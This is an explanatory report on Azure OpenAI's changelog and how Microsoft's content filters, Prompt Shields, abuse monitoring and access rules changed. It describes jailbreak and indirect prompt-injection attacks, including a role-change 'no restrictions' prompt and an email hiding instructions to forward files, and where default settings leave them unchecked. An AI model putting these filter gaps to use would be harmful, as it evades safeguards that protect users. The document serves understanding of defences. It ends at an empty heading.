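# Microsoft's "What's New in Azure OpenAI" changelog and the safety rules it records

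## What the changelog is and what its saved copies show

Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's cloud service for running models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Microsoft first offered it as a preview in November 2021, widened the preview in mid-2022 and made it generally available in January 2023, according to MSDynamicsWorld's *Microsoft makes Azure OpenAI Service generally available*. Microsoft publishes the service's changelog, *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, on its documentation site. Developers mostly use the changelog to find out which models they can run and where, but it also contains dated notices of many of the safety rules that Microsoft applies to these models and their users.

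Microsoft shortened the name "Azure OpenAI Service" to "Azure OpenAI" in 2025. Azure OpenAI is now part of Microsoft Foundry, a platform for AI models and agents that was first called Azure AI Studio and then Azure AI Foundry.

Companies can buy access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft or directly from OpenAI. The models are the same, and Microsoft develops the programming interfaces (APIs) with OpenAI so that customers can switch sellers without much trouble, but the service around them differs. Azure customers can keep traffic on private network connections, choose among Microsoft's regions, and work under Microsoft's own filters and conditions. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Launches Azure OpenAI* (2023) listed security, compliance, data privacy and "built-in Responsible AI capabilities" as the advantages Microsoft put forward at launch. These are a seller's claims, but they show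 that Microsoft marketed the safety rules as part of the product from the start.

To use a model on Azure, a customer creates a deployment, which is the customer's own running instance of one version of the model. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI in Azure AI Foundry Models model versions* explains that the customer can let the deployment update to newer versions automatically. The customer can also choose filter settings for each deployment, so two deployments of the same model in one company can run under different filters.

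Microsoft releases most things in two stages. A preview is a trial version under looser terms, and general availability means Microsoft supports the product for ordinary business use. When GPT-4 Turbo arrived as a preview in November 2023, for example, Microsoft advised customers against using it in production and planned to upgrade it in place once a stable version existed. APIs go through the same two stages, so a feature can be available for months only to customers who use a preview version.

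Microsoft controls use of the service in three ways. Content filters are classifiers that check each prompt and output for harmful material and can block it. Through abuse monitoring, Microsoft looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's requests. Access rules, called Limited Access, require customers to apply for certain models or settings, and in the early years required them to apply for the service as a whole. AIwire's *Microsoft Announces GA of Azure OpenAI Service with Plans to Add ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the January 2023 launch announcement included both the filters and the application process, in which applicants had to describe what they meant to build.

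### How the page works

The changelog groups entries under month headings, newest first, and gives no exact day for most of them, whereas OpenAI dates the entries in its own API changelog to the day. Some months, such as January 2024, have no heading. Safety changes are mixed in with regional launches, price changes and software versions, so anyone who wants the history of the rules has to pick them out. In July 2024, for example, Microsoft announced DefaultV2, a new default set of filters, between a notice about the small model GPT-4o mini and one about a new API version, a little above a list of 21 regions where customers could run GPT-4o. The same month's entries include a notice of an extra charge for a file search tool. Microsoft gathered several safety changes under one heading, "Responsible AI", only in November 2023.

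Microsoft's staff used the changelog as a reference. In March 2023, Vanjara (2023) asked on Microsoft's support forum, in *How can we disable content_filtering?*, how to turn off the filters because they were blocking a project to classify offensive content. Three days later, a Microsoft employee replied by pointing to the changelog's December entries, where Microsoft had announced a process for requesting exemptions. Those entries were therefore online by then.

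### Three copies compared

Microsoft updates the page in place, so its history has to come from saved copies, which preserve its text as of known dates. Three of these copies span almost two years.

| Copy saved on | Newest month | Oldest month | Number of month headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2024 | July 2024 | December 2022 | 19 |
| 18 February 2025 | February 2025 | December 2022 | 26 |
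| 18 May 2026 | May 2026 | December 2024 | 14 |

Between the first two copies, Microsoft added seven months of entries at the top and removed none from the bottom. Sometime in the next fifteen months, it deleted everything before December 2024, which removed 23 of the 26 month headings in the February 2025 copy. The deleted entries include those on filtering becoming the default, DefaultV2, and the use of AI to review flagged prompts. The page has no note about the deletion, and the closing links directly follow the December 2024 entries.

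Routine housekeeping seems the most likely explanation for the removal of the safety entries. There is no sign that Microsoft singled them out. Old region lists and notices about long-retired models disappeared too, and most of that was clutter for a developer choosing a model in 2026. Still, a customer who opened the page in May 2026 could no longer learn from it when filtering became the default. The documentation's source files are in a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, so a determined reader could probably recover the older text there.

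The changelog may also be missing its earliest entries. By the time of Microsoft's *Public preview* (2022), an announcement of 24 May 2022, approved customers could use 25 OpenAI models on Azure. Yet the July 2024 copy, the oldest of the three, starts at December 2022, as does the February 2025 copy. It is unclear whether Microsoft wrote entries during the first year of the preview and later deleted them. One December 2022 entry suggests that the filters had been on earlier, since Microsoft promised in it that the filters, then temporarily off by default, would be "re-enabled" early the next year.

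### Entries that Microsoft rewrote

Microsoft also edits old entries while they are still on the page, most visibly by changing product names. In the July 2024 copy, under May 2024, Microsoft told customers to deploy GPT-4 Turbo "from the Studio UI". In the February 2025 copy, the same entry sends them to the "Azure AI Foundry portal", a later name that Microsoft used in its announcements at the Ignite conference in November 2024. The *Diff Insight Report* (2024) by autotaker, a machine-generated digest of edits to the documentation, shows the renaming under way on 7 December. The renaming також introduced an error into a September 2024 entry about a redesign of Azure OpenAI Studio, which now refers to customers who switch back to the "legacy Azure AI Foundry portal", though the portal did not have that name at the time.

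The next name change also led to edits in older entries. In the May 2026 copy, entries from May and August 2025 use the name Microsoft Foundry. But Brady (2025) still used the older name in a roundup from 3 September 2025, *What's new in Azure AI Foundry*, and so did Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) on 7 October. By 18 December, Microsoft (2025) had switched to the new name. The older entries were not all updated, and a note from January 2025 still says "Azure AI Foundry".

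Between July 2024 and February 2025, Microsoft made two edits that changed more than names. It had first announced GPT-4o mini, in an entry under July 2024, as a preview model for early access. In the later copy, that entry has been replaced by one announcing the model as "available for deployment", with no mention of the early-access stage. Microsoft also added a warning to the May 2024 entry on GPT-4 Turbo, telling customers that an automatic upgrade would remove several image-reading features they might depend on. The warning isn't in the July 2024 copy, but a reader of the later copy would reasonably assume that customers had it in May.

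Smaller corrections continued in 2025. autotaker's *Diff Insight Report* (2025) has a one-line fix to a model name in the changelog file that June.

The safety entries were better preserved. Those that appear in both of the older copies match almost word for word, apart from house style changes such as "may" becoming "might" in the description of prompt attacks. The December 2024 entry on access to OpenAI's o1 model also kept its meaning from February 2025 to May 2026. The February 2025 copy therefore looks like a fair guide to what Microsoft had published earlier about the filters and access rules, at least back to July 2024. There is no older copy to check it against for the period before that.

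### What Microsoft left out

The changelog can also omit a change entirely. On 24 February 2026, *New Azure Open AI models bring fast, expressive, and real‑time AI experiences* (Moneypenny, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, announced three models: the speech models GPT-Realtime-1.5 and GPT-Audio-1.5, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model for long tasks that involve using tools. All three began rolling out that day. The changelog's February 2026 section lists the two speech models but doesn't mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

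The changelog lists an earlier coding model, GPT-5-Codex, under September 2025, so Microsoft had no general rule against including coding models. Every model that Microsoft added between October 2025 and May 2026 works with sound or images. Over the same period, Microsoft covered GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in its monthly developer blog, but none of them is in the May 2026 copy of the changelog. Microsoft had stopped adding OpenAI's main Azure models to the page, though it still introduced the page as a summary of "the latest releases".

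The changelog also omits some changes to the documentation of the content filters. The clearest example is from late September 2024, when Microsoft reworked its guides to the filters and moved the table of permitted settings into a new shared file. The changelog file is not among the files changed in the edition that autotaker published on 26 September. Most of that work was reorganisation, which few people would expect Microsoft to announce, but it shows that the wording of the rules can change on the policy pages without an entry in the changelog. None of the three copies has an entry for a much larger change, the end of the general registration requirement for Azure OpenAI.

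A dated copy of the page is good evidence that Microsoft had announced a change by that date. For example, DefaultV2 was public by 24 July 2024, whatever happened to its entry afterwards. The month heading is somewhat weaker evidence, because Microsoft has put later text under earlier months. The entries on filters contain no test results, so they are not evidence that the filters worked. If a month has no safety entry, Microsoft may still have changed the rules that month and announced the change elsewhere or not at all.

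### New addresses and successors

The page has moved as Microsoft reorganised its AI products. *Azure OpenAI Service Documentation* (octalita, 2023), a May 2023 forum post from a Microsoft account, linked to it in the documentation for Azure Cognitive Services, the company's older family of ready-made AI tools. In its June 2025 roundup, Microsoft linked to it in a documentation section called "ai-services". Other Azure OpenAI pages had moved to an "ai-foundry" section by October 2025, but it is uncertain when the changelog moved.

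By May 2026 the changelog was in the documentation for "Foundry (classic)", under a label that restricted it to the classic portal and marked it as unavailable for the new one. The portals are websites where customers set up and manage their models. Customers can switch between the two, and Microsoft recommends the classic portal to those who work with several types of resource, including Azure OpenAI. Microsoft was still updating the changelog that month, adding notices of new guides to two speech models.

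In a list of resources for developers, Microsoft names two other places to look alongside the old changelog. One is a monthly list of new and updated documentation, which records rules in less detail than the changelog does. In the May 2026 edition, Microsoft (2026) listed six new and ten updated articles under Azure OpenAI, with a title and link for each but no description of what had changed. A customer could see that Microsoft had revised the article on quotas and rate limits, but would have had to compare versions to find out how.

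The other is the developer blog, which Nick Brady writes. It is much fuller, and each post has an exact date, although some editions cover two months. It covers the whole platform, including models from OpenAI's competitors such as Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, so news about Azure OpenAI takes up only part of each post. The October 2026 edition came out on 5 November and is mainly about tools for building agents, including browser automation and more resilient hosting.

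## How the content filters changed, from the changelog's entries

Microsoft announced changes to the content filters in ten different months of the changelog, from December 2022 to October 2025. Most of these entries are a few lines long and written for readers who already know how a filter handles a request.

The classifiers in a content filter are models trained to sort text or images into categories. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a documentation page saved in October 2024, the classifiers grade the severity of each prompt as safe, low, medium or high in four harm categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If any grade reaches the threshold set for the deployment, the service rejects the request and sends the customer's application an error. Otherwise, the model writes its answer and the classifiers grade that too. If the answer fails, the application receives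 an ordinary response with the text missing or cut short, and the field that records why the model stopped is set to "content_filter".

The default threshold is medium for both prompts and outputs in all four categories, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*. Under Microsoft's definitions for violence, a graphic scene in a novel is low, instructions for attacking a person are medium, and recruitment for a terrorist group is high. The default would allow the scene and block the other two.

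Some filters have two modes. In filter mode they block what they find, and in annotate mode they only report it to the application, which can then act on it. Microsoft also uses filter results to monitor for abuse.

The checks don't cover everything. Microsoft trained and tested the harm classifiers on eight languages and warned that quality might vary in others. In a conversation, the harm checks on input apply to the user's latest message. If the filters are down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. This keeps customers' products running during a fault, but the application can detect the missing filtering only by looking for an error message inside the response.

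### From off by default to DefaultV2

In December 2022, the filters were temporarily off by default, and Microsoft told customers who wanted them to ask Azure support. Customers who wanted to keep them off after the default changed back had to apply, and Microsoft would consider only low-risk uses. The changelog records the filters' return in a one-line entry for February 2023. Unless Microsoft turned them on earlier than that entry suggests, they were still off by default when it opened the service to general business use in January, even though the launch announcement had included them.

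In June 2023, Microsoft previewed filter configuration and annotations, which show the category and severity of what the classifiers found. At first, customers could only make the filters stricter than the default. In November 2023, Microsoft began letting any customer loosen them to block only high-severity content, though switching them off still required approval (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*).

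The same month, Microsoft added two optional kinds of detection, both off by default. One looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. Zarfati described it as looking for patterns in the prompt, such as role play or encoded text, rather than for harmful results. The other compares outputs with indexes of known text, such as song lyrics and articles, and of public code on GitHub. For code matches, the application also receives a link to an example of the source and its licence.

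In November, Microsoft also introduced blocklists, which let customers block chosen words or patterns, and a digital credential that marks images from OpenAI's DALL-E models as AI-generated. In March 2024, it added a dashboard so customers could see what their filters were catching and adjust them.

Jailbreak detection became part of Prompt Shields in March 2024, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*, a separate changelog for the service that supplies the classifiers. Prompt Shields also cover indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model will read. For example, an assistant that summarises email might open a message with instructions to forward the user's files. Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI* gives harmful output and data theft as the reasons for building the feature. The Azure OpenAI changelog lists the feature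 under May 2024.

That month Microsoft also opened asynchronous filtering to all customers. Many applications stream a model's answer, showing the text as the model writes it. Normally the service holds back each chunk of the answer and checks it before releasing it. With asynchronous filtering, it sends the text immediately and checks it afterwards. The answer appears faster and more smoothly, but the user may see harmful text before the filter stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the first words arrive before the filter detects protected text and ends the answer.

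Six months earlier, Zarfati had said this option was only for "approved, trusted customers" with uses such as search or summarisation, because of the delay in checking. Microsoft didn't explain in the May entry why customers no longer needed approval. A table in the October 2024 copy of its documentation still limits the option to approved customers. The table was probably out of date, but a customer reading both pages could not have been sure.

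In July 2024, DefaultV2 turned on some of the optional detection by default. It blocks jailbreak prompts and known text, and annotates known code without blocking it. Microsoft applied it to new deployments of GPT models but not to existing ones. This avoided a sudden change to customers' working products, but older deployments kept weaker protection until someone changed their settings.

Customers' control over the filters varied by model. In October 2024, Microsoft did not offer configurable filters for o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models.

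### One jailbreak prompt under the successive defaults

An example prompt illustrates the effect of these entries. A user tells a model that it is now a different chatbot with no restrictions, and asks for nothing violent, sexual or hateful. Microsoft gives a similar prompt as an example of an attack. The table assumes that the classifiers grade the prompt correctly and that the customer has changed no settings except where stated.

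| Date and setting | Checks on the prompt | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | None by default | The prompt reaches the model |
| March 2023 | Four harm categories | The prompt is safe in all four and reaches the model |
| December 2023, jailbreak option off | Four harm categories | The prompt reaches the model |
| December 2023, jailbreak option on | Harm categories and jailbreak detection | Filter mode blocks it; annotate mode flags it and lets it through |
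| August 2024, older deployment | Four harm categories | The prompt reaches the model |
| August 2024, new deployment | DefaultV2, including jailbreak detection | The application receives an error |

From March 2023 onward, the filters would also check the model's answer. If the prompt worked and the model wrote threats, the violence filter could still block them. But if the model only revealed the developer's confidential instructions, the answer would pass because it fell into none of the four harm categories.

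### Additions in 2025

In March 2025, Microsoft let customers choose a filter configuration for each request. A company could then use one deployment for both a children's tutor and a tool for crime researchers, with different thresholds for each. According to Microsoft's June 2026 configuration guide, the configuration chosen for a request overrides the deployment's setting, so a company can't tell from that setting alone which filters applied. Customers can only choose an existing configuration, and requests with images fall back to the default.

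Microsoft released spotlighting as a preview in May 2025. It adds special formatting to documents in the prompt to signal that the model should trust them less than the user's or developer's instructions. This is meant to make the model less likely to obey an attack that Prompt Shields fail to detect.

The last filter entry in the May 2026 copy, from October 2025, announced a filter that finds personal information in outputs and can block it. By June 2026, Microsoft also listed redaction as a possible result but still labelled the filter a preview.

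### The defaults in 2026

The defaults for text models in Microsoft's June 2026 documentation match DefaultV2. They set a medium threshold for the four harm categories, check prompts for jailbreak attempts, and check outputs for protected material.

Image generators have extra checks for public figures, deceptive pictures of political candidates, and characters owned by artists or studios. Their default harm threshold is less certain because Microsoft's pages disagree. In the copy of *Default content safety policies* saved in October 2024, the threshold for DALL-E was low, which is stricter than the threshold for text. By July 2025 Microsoft had changed it to medium for image generation models, and it was still medium in May 2026. But a related page covering models across Foundry, also saved in May 2026, listed the threshold for Azure OpenAI's image generators as low.

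The page specific to Azure OpenAI is probably the better guide, since its saved copies agree from July 2025 onward. If the page is right, Microsoft relaxed the image default between October 2024 and July 2025. Microsoft released GPT-image-1, a successor to DALL-E, in April 2025, and the threshold may have changed with the model. The February 2025 and May 2026 copies of the changelog together cover the whole period, and neither has an entry for the change.

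None of these default tables includes detection of indirect attacks. Microsoft treats it as optional, and it works only if the customer's application puts tags around the documents in a prompt. Without the tags, the service can't easily tell a pasted email from the user's own words. The email assistant described earlier therefore lacks this protection unless its developer knows about the feature, turns it on and adds the tags.

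Microsoft's June 2026 overview appears to swap the labels for the filter thresholds. A low threshold blocks the most, because it catches everything from low severity upward. The overview correctly describes what each threshold catches but labels low "least restrictive" and high "most restrictive", which could lead a cautious customer to choose the weakest setting.

### Guardrails for agents

Microsoft renamed the filters "guardrails" at its Ignite conference in November 2025. Microsoft had previously attached the filters to model deployments, and customers could now also attach them to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as search engines or databases.

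An agent can do damage without writing anything harmful to its user, for instance by sending private data to an outside service. In *Foundry Control Plane*, Microsoft employee slbird (2025) announced a public preview of checks at two more points, the tool call (the action and data the agent proposes to send) and the tool's response. Another new check, task adherence, looks for actions that drift from the agent's assigned task.

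An agent without its own guardrail inherits its model's, but a guardrail assigned to the agent replaces the model's completely. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose guardrail checks for violence in the user's input and the final output but has no controls on tools, so tool calls and responses go unchecked for violence whatever the model's settings. As of June 2026, spotlighting didn't work for agents, although they often read documents from unknown sources. Each point where content is checked adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to Microsoft's configuration guide, so developers of agents with many tool calls have a reason to leave some checks out.

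In June, Microsoft acknowledged in *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) that organisations' written policies often fail to become working controls, and it offered a common standard for placing checks on agents. In November, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) introduced Foundry Safety, a collection of guardrails, testing tools and a compliance dashboard. The guardrails run on a policy engine that combines fixed rules, classifiers and judgments by language models. Administrators can also set organisation-wide requirements for safety controls, including protection against indirect attacks, and see which deployments or agents break them. These requirements could close some of the gaps left by the defaults, but only in organisations that set them.

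According to Microsoft's roundup of the conference, guardrails with custom rules were still in private preview on 24 November 2026. The May 2026 copy of the changelog has no entry for the new name or the tool checks, so a customer relying on it would have missed the largest extension of the filters since DefaultV2.

### Accuracy and overblocking

Microsoft leaves test results out of the changelog and can also retune the classifiers without adding an entry. In June 2025 it wrote that it regularly adds defences to Prompt Shields as new types of attack appear. This makes sense for a security product, but a filter with the same name and settings can behave differently from one month to the next.

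One customer seems to have noticed such a change. In *Updates to content filtering?*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Donoher (2025) described using a GPT-4 prompt to convert incident reports into structured data. In July 2025, the filter blocked the prompt for suspected self-harm about 60% of the time. A few weeks later, the same prompt passed consistently with the same model and settings. Donoher asked for a timeline of filter updates, worried that another unannounced change might bring the problem back. A volunteer moderator, who does not work for Microsoft, replied that there was no public changelog for the classifiers. Nobody from Microsoft confirmed an update in the thread, so the cause remains uncertain.

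The reports described injuries, and Donoher suspected that these had set off the filter. If the injuries were accidental, the blocks were errors under Microsoft's definitions, which classify descriptions of accidental self-harm as safe. Vanjara had a similar problem in 2023 with a project to classify offensive content. Two forum posts aren't enough to tell how common the problem is, but both come from people doing legitimate work with unpleasant material. Such errors also cost money, because Microsoft charges for blocked prompts.

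Microsoft argues that strict defaults protect applications whose developers never open the settings, while other customers can adjust the filters. This is reasonable, and the wider choice of thresholds since November 2023 has strengthened the argument. But the severity levels are too coarse to suit every application. Microsoft grades some historical references to the Holocaust as medium-severity violence even when the writer doesn't endorse it, so the default filter could block material in a history course with the classifier working correctly. The course's developer could raise the threshold to high without approval, but the filter would then also allow instructions for attacking a person, which Microsoft grades as medium too.

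## How abuse monitoring changed, from Microsoft's policy pages

Content filters check each request separately, so someone whose prompt is blocked can reword it and try again. Abuse monitoring is meant to catch people who keep trying. It covers everything a customer sends through an Azure OpenAI resource, which holds the customer's deployments, so a company can face consequences for what its users type. Microsoft explained this coverage in a post about a separate tool for finding abusive individuals among a customer's users.

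The changelog has only two main entries on monitoring, from December 2022 and November 2024. The rules are on two policy pages, one about abuse monitoring and one about data privacy. Microsoft edits both in place, but the privacy page ends with a short change log, which had five dated entries by May 2026. These pages and their saved copies, which start in June 2024, give a much fuller record than the changelog. They are better evidence of what Microsoft told customers it would do than of what its staff and systems did.

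### From classification to suspension

In the July 2025 copy of the abuse-monitoring page, Microsoft divided the process into four stages. First, classifiers grade prompts and outputs, as they do for the filters. Algorithms then look for patterns in a customer's use and score the likelihood of abuse. The score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional, as repeated jailbreak attempts do. Microsoft doesn't give the weights or the score that triggers a review, so customers can't tell how close they are to one.

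The third stage is a review of whether the system flagged prompts and outputs correctly. If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. Most customers then get a chance to explain the behaviour, or to stop it and prevent it from happening again. Microsoft may suspend or end access for customers who do neither, and if the abuse is severe or recurring, it may do so without giving them a chance to explain.

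### From human reviewers to AI models

In December 2022, before the service was generally available, Microsoft began letting customers apply to turn off the logging of requests and responses for low-risk uses. Microsoft wrote in that month's changelog entry that it kept these logs to detect misuse, but that many customers needed more control over their data.

On 23 June 2023, Microsoft moved its description of abuse monitoring from the privacy page to a separate page. A week later, Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Azure OpenAI Servicing and Privacy* (2023) summarised the terms for business readers. Under those terms, Microsoft stored prompts and outputs for 30 days, its employees reviewed flagged ones, and organisations that objected could request an exemption.

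Microsoft added AI review to its abuse monitoring in November 2024. In the changelog, it said the aim was to detect abuse more efficiently and to make monitoring possible without a person reading prompts. Since then, an AI model has reviewed a sample of the flagged prompts by default. An employee may review prompts if the automated review is unavailable or if its confidence is too low in a complex case.

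A line-by-line comparison by autotaker shows that Microsoft reworded this description in February 2025. Microsoft replaced "LLM" (large language model) with "automated means including AI models", which leaves room for other kinds of software. It had promised that "the system" would not store prompts reviewed this way, but now promised this only for "the abuse monitoring system". The narrower promise is probably more accurate, because other features of the service do store prompts. Microsoft also deleted a sentence saying that human review can make the analysis more accurate. The abuse-monitoring page has no change log, so a customer could find these edits only by comparing versions.

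In the latest revision listed in the privacy page's change log, dated 3 October 2025, Microsoft extended the page from Azure OpenAI to "Azure Direct Models", a group of models sold by Azure that includes OpenAI's and some from other developers. Anthropic's models seem to be outside the group, since Microsoft classes them as non-Microsoft products in a note on safety evaluations. A company that uses both GPT and Claude models through Foundry may therefore be subject to different monitoring rules for each.

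### The missing 30-day limit

Microsoft's privacy page, *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, included a clear rule on storage in June 2024 but no longer did by January 2025.

| Copy saved | Storage for abuse monitoring | Who reviews flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2024 | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Microsoft employees |
| 15 November 2024 | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Microsoft employees |
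| 4 January 2025 | No period stated | A language model by default, employees as necessary |
| May 2026 | No period stated | Automated means, including AI models, by default; employees as necessary |

The 30-day sentence was still on the page three days before the 18 November revision, in which Microsoft announced AI review. Microsoft most likely removed the sentence in that revision, though it could have done so when it revised the page again on 17 December. Neither revision's entry in the page's change log mentions the removal.

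At least one customer noticed and, in the Microsoft support forum post *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Simon, 2025), asked whether the limit still applied and requested a link to documentation. A Microsoft employee replied that the service still kept prompts for up to 30 days, but didn't link to a page with that figure and named only Microsoft's general data protection addendum as further reading. In January 2026, Lesson (2026) asked in *How can I get a zero data retention agreement* how to avoid storage altogether, because Lesson's platform handles property appraisals that contain names and financial data. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff again gave 30 days as the standard maximum.

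The two answers agree, and nothing on the policy pages contradicts them, so a 30-day maximum probably still applies. It is less clear whether Microsoft still stores every prompt. The newer text describes taking a sample after the system detects signs of abuse, and Microsoft wrote in a community post that it stores the data selected for human review, which suggests ordinary prompts might never be stored. But the May 2026 copy still has a rule limiting which stored prompts reviewers can open, which would have little purpose if Microsoft stored only prompts already selected for review.

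Only authorised Microsoft employees can see stored prompts. They need a manager's approval, work on secured workstations, and look up individual requests by ID. In 2024, they could open only data that the monitoring system had flagged. By May 2026, Microsoft also allowed them to open prompts that were part of a potentially abusive pattern, so a reviewer could read a prompt that looked harmless by itself.

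The stored data stays in the geography of the customer's resource, even if the customer chooses a "Global" deployment. For models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers are also located there. With a Global deployment, however, the model may process prompts in any geography where Microsoft runs it, so prompts can leave Europe.

Neither OpenAI nor the other developers whose models the page covers receive the prompts or outputs. This is important to companies that don't want to share data with an AI developer. It also means OpenAI can't search Azure customers' prompts for misuse of its models and has to rely on Microsoft to do it.

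### A law firm's prompts with and without the exemption

Suppose a law firm uses a model to summarise evidence in assault cases. Its prompts quote threats and describe injuries, and the classifiers grade many of them as medium- or high-severity violence. The firm has set its filter to block only high-severity content, so most of the prompts get through. But abuse monitoring also uses these grades, and after a busy month the system flags the firm's use as potentially abusive.

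Under standard monitoring, an AI model may review a sample of the flagged prompts. If it classifies them as legal work, the review should end there. If its confidence is low, a Microsoft employee can read the stored prompts, including the witness statements in them, and correct the mistaken flag. If the employee also misjudges the prompts, the firm receives an email and will usually have a chance to explain.

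But the firm may not be allowed to let outsiders read witness statements. It can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which is open mainly to customers with a Microsoft account team. If Microsoft approves, it no longer stores the firm's prompts for abuse monitoring, and its employees don't review them. An AI model may still check prompts as they arrive and outputs as the service generates them. If the model's result is uncertain, no employee can read the prompts to decide whether they are abusive.

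The firm can still receive an email about suspected abuse, and Microsoft advises exempted customers to be ready to respond to avoid an interruption. If the automated review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the firm's access. It may also ask the firm to accept human review again, to reduce the risk that its service is slowed or suspended later. The firm would then have to weigh its duty to its clients against keeping the service running.

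The exemption sounded more complete in 2024, when Microsoft described it as an exemption "from abuse monitoring and human review" and referred to monitoring as "configured off". The January 2025 copy was the first of the four to have a warning that AI review might continue, but it did not yet include terms on limiting access or returning to human review. Those terms are in the May 2026 copy, and Microsoft probably added them in its October 2025 clarifications on severe or recurring abuse.

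The stated grounds for applying also changed. In both 2024 copies, Microsoft offered the exemption to customers with sensitive data and a low likelihood of misuse, and required them to attest to specific uses. The July 2025 description does not list a low likelihood of misuse as a condition, though Microsoft may still consider risk when it assesses applications.

### Checking that storage is off

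An approved customer can check that Microsoft has turned off storage. On the resource's overview page in the Azure portal, the customer opens the "JSON view", which shows the resource's settings as structured text, and looks in the list of capabilities for "ContentLogging" with the value "false". Azure's command-line tool gives the same result. The entry appears only if storage is off, so an administrator who doesn't find it should assume that standard monitoring applies, rather than look for a value of "true".

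The check covers only storage for abuse monitoring, so it doesn't show whether automated review is running. It also doesn't cover features that store data for the customer's own use. For example, the Responses API keeps conversation histories, and "stored completions" saves prompts and their answers for testing or training models. Customers can delete this data, but a firm that wants nothing stored has to get the exemption and avoid these features.

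The first moderator to answer Lesson said there was no self-service plan for zero retention and recommended asking Microsoft for contractual assurances. The answer did not mention modified monitoring. Two days later, a volunteer moderator explained the exemption, the ContentLogging check and the problem with features that store data.

Some models have exceptions too. When Microsoft opened an early access "playground" for a new version of GPT-4o in August 2024, it kept monitoring on for everyone, including exempted customers. By June 2026, Microsoft was warning that some advanced models might have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off. It didn't name the models or give the criteria, so customers can't plan for them.

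### Confidentiality against detection

Customers who want the exemption often have obligations to other people. A hospital or bank may have no legal right to let Microsoft store its records and show them to reviewers. Lesson's company had made privacy commitments to its own customers. Microsoft acknowledges in its policy that customers may not want, or may not have the right, to permit storage and human review.

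The argument for human review is that some cases are hard to judge without it. Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" when people don't review prompts. Microsoft could then miss a customer who is misusing the service, or wrongly accuse one like the law firm. Without stored prompts, an employee also can't check whether a series of requests was part of a deliberate attempt at misuse.

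AI review reduces the conflict because Microsoft can examine prompts without storing them or showing them to anyone. But under standard monitoring, human reviewers still handle the cases that automated review can't settle, and customers exempted from human review have the least protection from mistakes in those cases. Microsoft has published no error rates for either kind of review, so customers have to decide whether to seek an exemption without knowing how much accuracy they would give up.

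### Evidence of enforcement

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the company sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 over a network it calls Storm-2139, and named four defendants in February 2025. Microsoft accused the network of reselling unlawful access to AI services, including Azure OpenAI. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network used, but the company didn't disclose whether abuse monitoring had helped uncover the scheme.

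There is little public evidence about more ordinary cases. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) reports over 11,000 submissions to the company's security response centre in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. But the centre investigates reported problems across Microsoft's products, so these numbers don't measure action against Azure customers. Neither the report's sections on monitoring and incident response nor the policy pages include a count of customers flagged, warned or suspended. Microsoft doesn't appear to publish one anywhere else, so outsiders can't tell how often employees read customers' prompts or how many suspensions were mistakes.

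## Who may use which model, from access rules and launch notices

Microsoft uses Limited Access to decide who can run a model, while content filters and abuse monitoring apply once the model is running. In 2023, every Azure OpenAI customer needed Microsoft's approval. By 2026, Microsoft required approval only for certain models and for the largest changes to safety settings.

The evidence comes from the changelog, two copies of Microsoft's access page, and launch posts on Microsoft's blogs. These sources reliably show what Microsoft asked of customers at a given time, but they don't give the number of customers who applied or the number it refused. The launch posts are also advertising and can be vague about who has to wait for access.

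### Approval for every customer

After Azure OpenAI became generally available in January 2023, customers still had to apply, and Microsoft's approval covered only the uses they had declared. At first, a customer with a new use had to apply again. From March 2023, existing customers could instead attest to further uses on a form. A bank that had registered for a customer-service chatbot, for example, would have had to fill in the form before using the same model to summarise contracts.

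When Microsoft released GPT-4 as a preview in March 2023, existing customers had to apply for it separately. Microsoft ended the waitlist that September and announced that GPT-4 was available to all Azure OpenAI customers. The same entry reminds readers that registration was still required for every model, so this meant all approved customers.

The rules were much the same in July 2024. According to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, the service was open only to "approved enterprise customers and partners". The registration form listed uses based on the models a customer had selected, and customers could use the service only for the uses they ticked. Microsoft published examples of acceptable uses and of uses to avoid, but it made the final decision at its "sole discretion", based on eligibility criteria and vetting.

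### The end of general registration

By June 2026, Microsoft had made all Azure customers eligible for the models it sells on Azure, except those it designates as Limited Access. Customers could use the other models for any purpose that Microsoft's product terms and code of conduct did not prohibit, without first declaring it as they had to in 2024.

This saved customers a good deal of paperwork, but Microsoft no longer had a declared use that could have helped a reviewer judge whether a customer's prompts looked suspicious. Microsoft now has to rely more on what the filters and abuse monitoring detect.

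Microsoft didn't announce the change in the changelog, so it can only be dated from indirect evidence. In December 2024, autotaker published a comparison of documentation pages that includes the requirements for generating images with DALL-E. Readers needed an Azure subscription, which they could create for free, an Azure OpenAI resource and a deployment, but the list didn't include approval. By early March 2025, a table of usage limits that autotaker compared allowed student accounts and free trials 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per minute for most models. Students would have been unlikely to qualify as approved enterprise customers.

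General registration had therefore probably ended by December 2024, and almost certainly by March 2025. The December evidence is weaker because the guide could have left out a step.

### Restrictions on particular models

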